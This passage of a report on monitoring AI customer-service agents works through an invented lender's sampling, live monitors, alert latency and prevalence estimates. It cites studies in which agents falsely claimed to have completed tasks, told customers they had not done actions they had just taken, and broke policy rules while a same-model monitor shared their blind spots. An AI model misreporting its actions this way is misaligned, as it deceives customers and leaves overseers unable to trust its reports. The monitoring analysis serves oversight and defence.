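| 0.1% | 10 | 18% | 75% | 15 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 2% | 13% | 150 |

The reviewer still has to recognise the case. If reviewers recognise 80% of the cases they see, the chance of finding the 0.1% fault within a week falls from 75% to 67%. Somebody must then realise that one bad call may come from a fault that affects ten customers a day, and TSB's reviewers often failed to do this.

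### Whether AI agents make sampling obsolete

Sampling is better at finding common errors when one AI agent handles the calls than when a thousand advisers do, which is nearly the opposite of Aveni's claim that sampling stops working with AI agents. A sample of 200 calls spread over a thousand advisers leaves at least 800 of them unchecked that day, whereas 200 calls from one agent all provide evidence about the same system. If the agent mishandles one call in ten, the first day's sample will almost certainly include several examples.

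Errors confined to a rare request are harder to find. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) shows how concentrated an agent's errors can be. Huyut built a simulated bank with an operations manual that paraphrases EU law, then ran four mid-sized open models in five set-ups, for a total of 3,120 short conversations. The agents broke the manual's rules in 287 conversations. In 154 of these, they processed a customer's withdrawal from a loan when the rules did not allow it, usually because the 14-day limit had passed. In another 56, they refunded a disputed payment that the customer had reported after a 13-month limit. These two rules accounted for nearly three-quarters of the violations, while the agents followed the rule on identity checks every time.

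Huyut chose many cases close to the limits, so real agents may make these errors less often. But if ten of the lender's customers a day asked to cancel a loan after the deadline, and the agent wrongly agreed every time, a random sample could easily miss the fault for two weeks (the 0.1% row of the table).

The lender can shorten that time by sorting its calls by request and checking a few of each kind. Even if the agent mishandled only a third of late cancellations, a check of five such calls would have an 87% chance of including an error (1 − (2/3)⁵). But some errors depend on something less visible than the topic. In one of Huyut's set-ups, the agent had to search the manual for the relevant rule. It broke the rules in 10.3% of conversations where the search returned a relevant section and 17.1% where it did not. A customer's choice of words could affect whether the search finds the right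 section, so two calls about the same request could turn out differently.

A sample also goes out of date when the agent changes, even if the underlying model stays the same. One model in Huyut's study handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions, but only 82.1% when it had to search for the rules. The evidence that set-ups affect some models more than others fell just short of statistical significance. A lender that changes how its agent looks up policy should therefore check more calls for a while, as it would with a new agent.

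A monitor that checks everything can still miss the same error repeatedly if it makes that error itself. In Huyut's study, the second copy was a live monitor that checked every customer message and every action that would change an account before either went ahead. It cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of conversations without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests. But the share of loan withdrawals handled correctly stayed at 66.7%, probably because the monitor made the same mistake with dates as the agent.

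Something similar could happen with the ten vulnerabilities a day that the lender's monitor misses. If they are always the same kind of remark, such as a hint about a controlling partner, the monitor will never find that kind, however many calls it checks, and its reports won't show the gap. Ten calls a day is 0.1% of the total, so a weekly random sample has a 75% chance of including at least one, which a human reviewer might then recognise.

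Srikumar and Nguyen describe how the cybersecurity industry, faced with more network traffic than it could record, turned to sampling, for instance by logging one packet of data in every thousand. The precedent is loose, because a conversation left out of the sample may involve a customer with a claim to redress. Random sampling is a poor way to find every harmed customer, with or without AI agents, but it is a good way to discover what an agent and its monitor both get wrong.

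### When the agent's words and actions differ

Some harms don't show up in the conversation, so no method that relies on it will find them. If the agent says it has cancelled a payment but never sent the request, the transcript looks like good service, and even a reviewer with perfect judgement would pass it.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it false success when an agent fails a task but claims to have completed it. Advani analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from a public test in which software compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and claimed success at the end of 616 of those (36%). False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the result. This suggests that independent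 confirmation helps, though the evidence comes from a single kind of task. The figures may overstate outright fabrication, because any difference from the correct database counted as a failure, and some agents may have completed part of what they claimed.

Language models were bad at spotting these false successes. Advani tried five as judges with various instructions, and even let them see the correct task specification. Given one false success and one real success, the best arrangement rated the false one as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges seemed to take a confident closing message as proof of success. A simple statistical detector trained on the words in these conversations reached 83% on tasks it had not seen. For the same number of flags, detectors of this kind found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. This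 is one measurement of how much better selection can add to a fixed amount of human review, although it compares the detectors with a weak judge rather than a random sample.

Huyut found false success, in which the agent explicitly claimed to have done something it had not done, in only 0.1% of conversations. The tasks were shorter and the bank's software never rejected a request, which may explain much of the difference. The reverse was more common. In 26% of the 287 violations, the agent told the customer that it had not done something it had just done. Typically, the agent processed a late withdrawal from a loan, the customer asked for an exception, and the agent replied that the deadline had passed and it could not help. A reviewer who read only the transcript would record this violation as a correct refusal.

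The exact share is uncertain because two language models labelled the denials, and because the simulated customer's scripted request for an exception may have made the agent more likely to refuse. The models' labels did agree well with Huyut's own blind check of 100 conversations. *Lumen-bench* (2026), which tests models with harmful requests instead of customer service, also reports a similar pattern. In 8.6% of the cases where a model made substantive use of a tool, it paired a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection.

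One false claim can also lead to further mistakes. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a payment button, claimed to see a confirmation that its software had never displayed, and then added the unconfirmed trip to a calendar. The newest models still make false claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic now scores its Claude 5 models for false claims of completion, and that OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the faults of GPT-5.6 in coding work.

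A lender can catch most of these cases by comparing what the agent said with the record of its requests to other software, and then with the account itself. Checking the account is necessary because a request can fail or contain the wrong details. Negi and colleagues cite a voice system that scored 82.5% for choosing the right tool but got the whole request right only 33.0% of the time. Such an agent might correctly select "set up a payment plan" but enter the wrong amount.

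Published tests of voice agents seldom check account records. Negi and colleagues audited ten randomly chosen evaluation papers and found that none had verified an outcome against external records. However, many of the ten never claimed to measure outcomes, and an AI assistant drafted the audits. Of all 91 evaluations in the survey, 13 checked external records or the actions the agent had carried out. All 13 were among the 21 that evaluated task completion, so checking is fairly common where it is most relevant, although ten of the 13 used simulated customers or environments. A lender choosing a voice agent should ask whether the supplier used database records or the conversation to measure its success rate.

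### Customers who give up, and harm that appears later

When a customer abandons a chat, the transcript ends in much the same way whether she found the answer or gave up. A repayment plan can also look sensible at the time and fail three months later, when the customer has stopped buying her prescriptions to keep up with the payments. The lender needs evidence beyond the transcripts to detect either problem.

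Complaints reveal only some harms, because most customers with a problem never make one. In the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), 24% of people who had a problem with a credit product complained about it. The figure was also 24% for everyday bank accounts, and it ranged from 13% for mortgages to 33% for general insurance and protection. Among people who had recently drawn on a pension it was 37%, but that sample was small. When the FCA asked credit customers why they had not complained, 46% said there was no point because nothing would happen, 16% that complaining was too difficult and 13% that they did not know how. A third thought the problem too trivial, so not every unreported problem is a serious harm. In 57% of cases, people who complained or tried to complain to a financial firm found it difficult or could not do it at all.

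If 24% of the lender's 50 customers complained, it would receive 12 complaints for each day's missed vulnerabilities, compared with the 0.8 that its random sample finds. The true number is probably much lower. The survey's percentage covers people who knew they had a problem, and the bereaved customer may not know that the agent should have asked about her circumstances. Somebody who has stopped opening her post is also unlikely to complain. Complaints reveal cases that no reviewer thought to look for, but a fall in complaints might only mean that more customers have given up.

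Repeat contacts can reveal some of the customers who don't complain. The FCA's review of outcomes monitoring describes a small firm that examined complaint themes, customer feedback and repeat contacts, and found that routine queries were turning into complaints because customers got no clear updates and no one was in charge of their cases. The firm began a weekly review and gave unresolved queries to named staff. The invented lender could look for customers who call again within a week about the same thing, or who abandon a chat and then call. This can show that nobody solved a problem even when each call is faultless, but it misses customers who never come back.

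The lender can find some of those in account data, because payments continue or stop whether or not the customer gets in touch. The FCA describes a firm selling high-risk products that compared customers' net deposits with their declared income, examined each customer above a threshold, and closed the accounts of those who had borrowed to trade. The lender could likewise look for repayment plans that fail within three months, or for customers who keep up with a plan by running up an overdraft. A failed plan doesn't prove that the agent did anything wrong, since the customer may have lost her job the week after agreeing to it. Comparing the agent's plans with those that staff agreed for similar customers would give a better indication.

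Mystery shopping lets a lender test rare requests on purpose instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample. A tester can pose as someone who hints at a controlling partner or wants to cancel a loan on day 15. The tester also knows what the agent should have noticed, and can follow the case beyond the agent. In the test that Stevens describes, the shopper saw that the bank's specialist dealt with the immediate financial risk, discussed tools for controlling spending and suggested sources of mental health support, without making the shopper repeat the story.

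Stevens also stresses testing after a firm has made improvements. The FCA found one firm that had agreed to make several changes to its live chat, including staff training and better handling of escalated cases, but was still passing customers from one member of staff to another. A few mystery shoppers could have revealed that quickly. But they can't show how many real customers have the same experience, and they don't have to live on the money left after the repayments they agree to.

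## Latency: when an early flag changes the outcome

Finding the right conversation helps the customer only if someone can act before it is too late. Two delays come between a shortfall and any help. Detection latency runs from the shortfall to the flag, and response time runs from the flag to an action that helps the customer. Help arrives in time if

detection latency + response time < time left

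where the time left runs until the harm happens or becomes costly to undo.

Live monitoring shortens detection latency, but it speeds up the response only if software acts on the flag or someone is free to do so. A flag that appears within a second and then waits three days in a queue gets a later response than one from an overnight check whose results someone reads the next morning.

How much time is left to act depends on the harm. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Two hours would be a quick catch for a doubtful repayment plan, but it is slow for exposed data because the company can't recall copies already made.

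### One call, flagged at three different times

Suppose the bereaved customer's call is at three in the afternoon and the lender takes her first payment at nine the next morning. The shortfall is complete only at turn 9, but it makes sense to count the time from turn 4, when a monitor first has something to detect. At ten seconds a turn, the lender has 40 seconds to change the conversation and about 18 hours to stop the payment.

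| When the flag appears | Response | What the response can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 4 | Software prompts the agent immediately | The agent asks about her circumstances before offering a plan |
| Turn 4 | A supervisor opens the alert ten minutes later | The payment, but not the conversation |
| One hour after the call | A member of staff reads the flag that evening | The payment, but not the conversation |
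| One hour after the call | A member of staff reads the flag two days later | The lender can refund her and revise the plan |
| Three weeks later, in a sampled review | The reviewer contacts the arrears team the same day | The lender can refund her and stop the second monthly payment |

The second and third rows have the same result, so a live flag that waits for a supervisor helps this customer almost no more than a flag an hour after the call. The later flag may also be more reliable, because it takes into account how the call ended. But by then she has already agreed to the plan and will have to discuss it again. She may not answer the phone, but the lender can put the payment on hold without reaching her.

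By the time of the sampled review, she has paid £80 and perhaps gone without something else. A refund returns the £80 but may not cover the charge for missing another bill. The review still comes two weeks before her complaint, but the lender can't rely on it, because a random 2% sample probably won't include her call.

The lender can also allow more time for review by scheduling payments later. It chose to take the first payment the morning after the call. If its agent booked every first payment at least three working days ahead, overnight review would nearly always be quick enough, and customers who would rather pay sooner could ask to. With the current schedule, a call on a Friday afternoon leads to a payment on Saturday. If the arrears team returns on Monday, even an instant flag is too late unless software can hold the payment.

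### Which harms need live detection

The table gives invented examples. The times are rough, but the differences between them are large.

| Harm | Time left | Slowest check that could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a customer's new address to an abusive former partner | None once the agent has spoken | A check before the reply goes out |
| The agent tells a caller with chest pain to book a routine appointment | Minutes | A live flag, with an immediate correction or handover |
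| A customer says he may hurt himself tonight | Unknown, possibly minutes | A live flag, with a trained person free to take over |
| The agent cancels a home insurance policy from midnight by mistake | Hours | Same-day review |
| The agent agrees an unaffordable plan with a payment the next morning | Hours | Same-day review |
| The agent adds a wrong fee to next month's statement | Weeks | Weekly review |

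Live detection is necessary when the harm happens during the conversation or soon after. For the first three harms, the lender needs a block or a person ready to step in as well as a fast flag. For the last three, same-day or weekly review of every conversation would be enough, and a faster check would add little unless it also recognised more cases.

### Partnership on AI's criteria for real-time detection

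*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (Srikumar et al., Partnership on AI, 2025) offers a more general way to decide how robust real-time failure detection should be, based on three factors. It defines this detection as automated live monitoring that can halt the agent or pass the matter to a person.

| Factor | Calls for more real-time control | Calls for less | The invented lender's agent |
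|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes: how serious a failure could be | Access to sensitive personal and financial data, work in a regulated high-risk field, effects on health or wellbeing | Scheduling, summarising, writing short biographies | High |
| Reversibility: how easily someone can undo the action | Starting financial transactions, deleting data, sending communications | Working in a test environment, or through outside services that can sometimes undo an action | Irreversible, since it books payments and talks to customers |
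| Affordances: what the agent's design lets it do | Choosing and combining its own tools, remembering earlier sessions, planning at length | Fixed tools and workflows, limited memory | Low, if it has a few fixed tools and starts each call afresh |

Two of the three factors therefore favour real-time detection for the bereaved customer's call. That is a reasonable warning, but the criteria don't distinguish enough between customer service agents. All send communications and most handle personal data, so nearly all would score high on stakes and reversibility. A lender would learn more by applying the criteria to each action. For example, reading out opening hours needs much less control than changing an address or booking a payment.

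The example also shows why reversibility should be stated with a deadline. Starting a financial transaction counts as irreversible, but the lender can cancel this payment until nine the next morning. The entry for outside services that can sometimes undo an action fits this case better. If the lender treats the payment as irreversible as soon as it is booked, it will pay for a live monitor when same-day review might be enough.

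Her case also differs from the examples because the agent's mistake is failing to ask a question. That omission leads to a loss of money when the booking is made, so the booking is the natural place for a check. Partnership on AI recommends layering controls before an action, during it and across several steps. The lender could require a recorded question about income before any booking, run a live monitor for signs of distress, and review the whole call that evening.

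Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures. It supports its case by analogy, with evidence that failure detection has reduced harm in safety-critical industries. The lender would still have to find out whether it also reduces harm in conversations about debt.

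### How many customers a repeated fault affects

An AI agent can repeat the same mistake with one customer after another, so a fast flag may protect people who haven't called yet. Let c be nominal coverage and r be recall. If the checked calls are a random selection or all of them, each affected customer's call has a probability q = cr of leading to a detection. Let E be the expected number of affected customers up to and including the first one detected. There is always at least one. With probability 1 − q the check misses that customer, and the lender is back where it started. So

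E = 1 + (1 − q)E

which gives

E = 1/q = 1/(cr)

For a 2% sample with 80% recall, E is 1/(0.02 × 0.8) = 62.5, or about 63 customers. For a live monitor that covers every conversation with the same recall, E is 1/0.8 = 1.25. These are averages, and the sample's results vary widely. Half the time it finds a case within the first 43 affected customers, but about one time in 20 it takes more than 185.

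The formula counts customers up to the first call that the check will detect, but the fault may affect more customers before anyone looks at that call. The last column shows how many more customers are affected during the delay if the fault affects 50 a day, spread evenly over 24 hours.

| Method, at 80% recall | Expected customers up to the first detected case | Further customers before the flag appears |
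|---|---|---|
| Live monitor on every call | 1.25 | Almost none |
| Software review of every call, one hour later | 1.25 | About 2 |
| Software review of every call, one day later | 1.25 | About 50 |
| People review a 2% random sample, one day later | 62.5 | About 50 |
| People review a 2% random sample, three weeks later | 62.5 | About 1,050 |

The last two rows differ only in timing. Reviewing the same sample the next day would spare about 1,000 customers. It would need no new software or extra reviewers once the backlog was gone, so it may be possible even for a firm that can't afford to check more calls.

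This assumes that detections are independent and that the recall figure holds for this particular fault. If the monitor tends to miss the same errors as the agent, its recall here could be close to zero, and there would be no useful limit on the expected number of affected customers.

### From a first flag to a pattern

The lender can't conclude from a first flag that it has a repeated fault. When shortfalls are rare, most flags are false, and even a real case may be a one-off. If the arrears manager suspects a pattern only after three real cases, the expected number of affected customers triples, to about 188 with the 2% sample and 3.75 with the live monitor.

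Somebody also has to notice that the three cases are related, which is unlikely if three reviewers each correct one call. The lender can keep a running count of flags by type and set a threshold that triggers an investigation. Suppose its monitor normally raises four flags a day, most of them false, for bereavements that the agent didn't follow up. If flags arrive independently, ten or more will appear on about 0.8% of ordinary days, so an alarm set at ten would go off needlessly about three days a year.

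Suppose an update makes the agent ignore ten more bereavements a day. The monitor catches eight of them, which raises the average from four flags a day to 12. The alarm has a 76% chance of going off on the first day and a 94% chance by the end of the second.

A daily alarm is less useful for a small fault. If the update adds only two missed bereavements a day, the average rises to 5.6 flags, and the daily alarm has about a one-in-three chance of going off within a week. A weekly alarm set at 37 flags would raise false alarms about as rarely, but would have about a two-in-three chance of catching this fault in the first full week. The lender could run both alarms.

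The number of failures still matters when a live monitor prevents the harm. If the monitor prompts the agent every time the agent ignores a customer's mention of a bereavement, customers may notice nothing wrong, and the lender may not realise that its agent depends on the monitor for something it should do by itself.

The FCA describes a smaller firm that did something similar without complex systems. Its tracker prompted action when complaints reached a set level, when the same root cause kept recurring, or when staff missed vulnerability flags. The regulator found that many firms set thresholds without clearly explaining how those thresholds indicated good or poor outcomes. The lender could explain its alarm threshold of ten by showing how rarely an ordinary day reaches that number and how many customers would have to be affected to trigger the alarm.

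### Flags that nobody acts on

The equation at the start of this section has no solution if nobody responds. One lawsuit alleges this kind of failure at OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, the company's general chatbot, and his parents sued that August.

Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's moderation software analysed every message and image their son sent. According to the complaint, the software marked 377 messages as self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The parents say OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, directed their son to safety resources or sent messages to human reviewers, but that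 its systems never stopped a conversation. They contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted books.

If these allegations are correct, detection was almost immediate, but the response the parents wanted never came. An alarm set to go off at ten flagged messages a week would have done so before April. The complaint also alleges that the system failed to recognize the risk in the last image he sent, on the day he died, and scored it 0% for self-harm risk. A company that waited for one decisive flag would have missed that image, but a count of flags over several weeks would not have depended on it.

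In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied responsibility for the teenager's death, saying that ChatGPT did not cause it and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. Both sides could be right about how ChatGPT responded, since an agent can recommend help many times in conversations that nobody stops. They disagree about whether that response was enough and whether it affected what happened.

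The Raines' case remains unresolved, and there appears to be no published trial date or ruling on their allegations. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', to be coordinated. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts 12 and lists unsettled legal questions, such as whether a chatbot is a product or a service. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

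OpenAI has changed its product since Adam Raine's death. Fortune (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5, released that August, made significant progress in reducing sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) and avoiding emotional reliance. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that on the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post, which the *First Amended Complaint* quotes, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

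A better-behaved model falls short less often, but someone still has to decide who should respond to a flag. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI flagged messages in which users threatened to harm others, but did not at the time refer conversations about self-harm to law enforcement.

Other plaintiffs allege that OpenAI also failed to act on a flag about a threat to others. In seven lawsuits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, families claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that students, teachers, a principal and others who were present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints in September.

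A lender faces less extreme decisions, but it too needs to make them in advance. For each type of flag, it should name who responds, set a deadline and decide what software does if the deadline passes. For the bereaved customer, the software could hold the payment automatically if nobody has opened the flag by eight in the morning. The lender should also record when each flag appeared, when someone opened it, what they did and how the customer fared. The FCA found that some firms had no complete trail from issue to action to outcome. (Such a record may also show what the firm knew and when.)

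With those times, the lender can calculate the share of shortfalls that it finds and acts on before the deadline. If its monitor finds 40 of the day's 50 missed vulnerabilities and staff reach 60% of those customers before the payment, the lender helps 24 of the 50 in time, or 48%. Raising recall from 80% to 90% would help three more customers, while reaching 90% of the flagged customers in time would help 12 more.

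### Developers who seldom watch their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found little live monitoring and intervention among experienced software developers. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

The developers limited what agents could do, planned tasks with them and reviewed the results, but rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted, and those who did usually skimmed it. They were more likely to notice indirect signs of trouble, such as a task taking unusually long. The researchers suggest that developers felt little need to watch because they gave agents small, quick tasks and could check each result.

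Stepping in partway through didn't always work either. One developer said that an agent given a correction "doesn't get back on track", so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A lender can't easily restart a conversation with a grieving customer. The lender should measure how often its agent follows live prompts before relying on them, because if the agent ignores one at turn 5, there is less time to try something else.

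The interviews are weak evidence of how customer service teams would behave, since the sample was small and the agents wrote code. It also made some sense for the developers to rely on later review, because a developer can often read the code before anyone uses it. The lender could similarly let its agent propose a plan and delay the payment until a check is complete. But it would be unwise to rely on a supervisor to read a screen of live conversations closely all day.

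### Whether faster alerts improve outcomes

The studies of customer-facing AI agents described so far measured whether a monitor noticed or stopped a shortfall. None compared how real customers fared with and without a live alert. Huyut's test comes closest. A live check reduced rule violations, but the bank and its customers were simulated.

The FCA describes a firm that introduced in-app chat because customers wanted a more direct way to raise queries. The firm later added AI that sent customers to the right team, and a chatbot that looked for keywords suggesting vulnerability and passed those cases on for priority handling. Over six months, the average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and the average resolution time fell from four days to under three hours.

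The resolution time is more informative, because a two-minute first response might be only an acknowledgement, while a resolution in three hours could easily come before a payment the next morning. However, neither figure measures the effect of the vulnerability keywords, because the firm changed several things, and the chat and the routing could account for the whole improvement. The FCA doesn't report how many vulnerable customers the keywords found or missed, how much sooner those customers got help, or whether they ended up better off.

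The invented lender could test the effect of speed by running the same live detector on every call and randomly splitting customers into two groups. In one group, the flag would prompt the agent immediately. In the other, it would go to staff the same afternoon, so that nobody went without help. Reviewers who didn't know each customer's group would confirm which cases were real. After three months, the lender would compare failed plans, refunds and complaints between the groups.

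With 40 real cases flagged a day, each group would gain about 20 a day. If 40% of plans failed after same-day help and 30% after live help, the lender would need roughly 350 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, which would take under three weeks to collect. If live help reduced failures only to 35%, the lender would need nearly 1,500 cases in each group, which would take about ten and a half weeks.

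## Evidential value: what each method can prove

A firm will eventually have to convince others of what its monitoring found. It may need to show a customer, a manager, the FCA or a court what happened in one conversation, how common a shortfall is, that a control works, or that a remedy improved outcomes. Evidential value is how well a record supports a particular claim, and a record that proves one of these claims can be almost useless for another.

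| Claim | Live flags | Automated review of every finished conversation | Random human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in one conversation | Good evidence of what the monitor detected and when | Good, because it covers every call from start to finish | Good for the calls in the sample, which will probably not include the one in dispute |
| How common a shortfall is | Poor without known error rates | Poor without known error rates | Good, though imprecise for rare shortfalls |
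| That a control works | Shows that the control ran | Shows which failures remain, if the software can recognise them | Shows which failures remain, including some that software misses |
| That a remedy improved outcomes | Poor, since flags can fall for other reasons | Useful if the same software reviews both periods | Good in combination with account records, but slow |

### What happened in one conversation

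Five weeks after her call, the bereaved customer complains that the agent set up payments without asking whether she could afford them. To answer her, the lender needs more than a transcript to reconstruct the call.

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The recording, including what the agent's voice actually played | Whether she said "died" or "tried", and whether she heard each question before she interrupted |
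| The transcript that the agent worked from, with times | What the agent had to go on at turn 5 |
| The versions of the model and its instructions, and any policy text it looked up | Whether the agent ignored good instructions or followed bad ones |
| The agent's requests to other software, and the results | Whether it booked the plan, when, and for how much |
| The flag, with its time, its reason, the passage concerned, and the monitor's version and threshold | What the monitor detected, and whether there was still time to act |
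| The response to the flag | Who opened it, what they decided and what they did |

The lender can't recover missing records by running the call again. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that an agent given the same task twice may produce different results. If the lender replays turn 4 and the agent asks about her circumstances, that shows the agent can ask, but not whether it asked in March. The original model may also no longer be available. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* mentions a firm that had to redesign a product when the supplier retired the model it used.

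The records may be in several places. People at NIST's workshops described difficulties with logging across distributed infrastructure, where parts of a system run separately. One call to the lender might pass through a telephone company, a transcription service, a model provider and the lender's own booking system, each with its own log and clock. If the monitor flagged the call 10 seconds before the agent booked the plan, but the monitor's clock was 15 seconds fast, the logs will show the flag 5 seconds after the booking, and the lender will appear to have had no chance to stop the booking. A shared reference number for each call and synchronised clocks would prevent most such problems, but the lender has to agree on them with its suppliers before anything goes wrong.

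The flag is weak evidence that the agent failed her, because only about 17% of the lender's flags are correct and a language model can write a persuasive reason for a wrong one. The flag is useful because it points to turns 4 and 9, which a person can then read to decide whether the agent failed her.

### The screenshot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

When a company has poor records, the customer's records may decide a dispute. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel.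 Moffatt bought tickets and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduced fare.

Moffatt kept a screenshot of the reply and sent it to Air Canada, whose representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to 812.02 with interest and fees.

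Missing evidence weakened the airline's defence. The airline relied on the terms of its tariff but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, and it provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The tribunal rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

The Canadian small-claims decision shows why an exact record matters, although it doesn't bind a British court and the two sides didn't dispute the chatbot's words. One screenshot was enough because it showed exactly what the chatbot said. A customer on the telephone usually has no such evidence, so the lender's recording may be the only good record. If a tribunal learns that the lender deleted the recording, it may well prefer the customer's account.

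A real-time block could have stopped the chatbot's answer from reaching Moffatt. Once Moffatt had received the answer and bought the tickets, no monitoring method would have changed what Air Canada owed Moffatt. A search of every stored chat for "90 days" could still have shown the airline how many other passengers had received the same advice, whereas a 2% sample would probably have missed Moffatt's chat.

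### Why a flag count is not a harm count

The invented lender's monitor flags 239 of the day's 10,000 calls. A dashboard that reported this as "239 vulnerable customers failed" would be wrong, because 199 of those flags are false and the monitor missed ten other customers. Checking every call removes sampling error, but the monitor's mistakes still affect the total.

If the lender knows how often the monitor errs, it can correct the count. Let s be the flagged share, p the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The flags come from real cases that the monitor catches and sound calls that it wrongly flags:

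s = rp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives p = (s − f) / (r − f). Statisticians usually write this with specificity, the share of sound conversations that the monitor correctly leaves alone, which is 1 − f:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. For the lender, the estimator gives (0.0239 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0039 / 0.78, or 0.5%, which is correct. The table shows what happens if the lender misjudges its monitor's accuracy. The flagged share is 2.39% in every row.

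| Recall | Specificity | Estimated prevalence | Missed vulnerabilities a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 0.5% | 50 |
| 70% | 98% | 0.57% | 57 |
| 90% | 98% | 0.44% | 44 |
| 80% | 98.5% | 1.1% | 113 |
| 80% | 97.5% | Below zero | Impossible |

Changing the assumed recall by ten percentage points hardly affects the answer, but raising the assumed specificity by half a point more than doubles it. This is because sound calls outnumber faulty ones by 199 to one. Half a percent of the sound calls is about 50 calls, so lowering the assumed false-alarm rate by half a point means counting about 50 more flags as real. The last row fails because a monitor with that false-alarm rate would produce about 249 false flags a day, more than the 239 flags the lender has.

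The lender therefore can't rely on the specificity quoted in its supplier's brochure. A monitor with 98% specificity in test conversations could easily have 97% or 99% with the lender's own customers, and the figure may shift whenever the agent, the monitor or the mix of callers changes. Few suppliers will know it to within half a point for any group of customers.

### Getting the error rates from people

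The lender can measure the error rates by having people check a random selection of calls, flagged and unflagged alike, without knowing which are which. If its reviewers check 200 calls a day for 15 days, the 3,000 calls should divide roughly like this:

| | Missed vulnerability | Sound call |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 2,925 |

Recall comes from the first column (12 of 15, or 80%) and specificity from the second (2,925 of 2,985, or 98%). Both calculations require the unflagged sessions in the bottom row, so Snowflake could not calculate its detector's recall by reviewing only flagged sessions.

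The monitor caught 12 of the 15 real cases in the sample, but with so few cases its true recall could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%, at 95% confidence. The lender can also estimate prevalence from the same sample, without using the monitor. Fifteen cases in 3,000 is 0.5%, plus or minus about 0.25 percentage points, which means between 25 and 75 customers a day.

Can the monitor make that estimate sharper? Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proposed a general way to combine the two kinds of evidence in *Prediction-powered inference*. Software scores every conversation, people check a random selection, and the differences between them correct the software's total:

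prevalence = flagged share of all calls + average of (human verdict − flag) in the checked calls

The verdict and the flag each count as 1 for a shortfall and 0 otherwise, so subtracting the flag from the verdict gives 1 for a miss and −1 for a false alarm. In the table above, the average difference is (3 − 60) / 3,000, or −1.9%. Adding it to the flagged share of 2.39% gives an estimate of 0.49%. This estimate is right on average however bad the monitor is, and the lender doesn't need to know the monitor's error rates in advance.

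A bad monitor does make the estimate less precise, though. This one's many false alarms widen the margin to about 51 customers a day either way, twice the margin of the human count alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic later published a version that gives unreliable software less weight, which reduces the margin to about 24, scarcely better than ignoring the monitor. If the false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, the same method would give a margin of about 20.

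For a rare shortfall, it works better to let the flags decide which calls people check. Suppose the reviewers take 50 random flagged calls and 150 random unflagged ones each day. The lender multiplies each group's rate of real cases by that group's share of all calls, then adds the two results. After 15 days the margin is roughly 14 customers a day, and a purely random selection would need about three times as many checks to match it. (The margin is rough because the unflagged calls would include only two or three real cases.)

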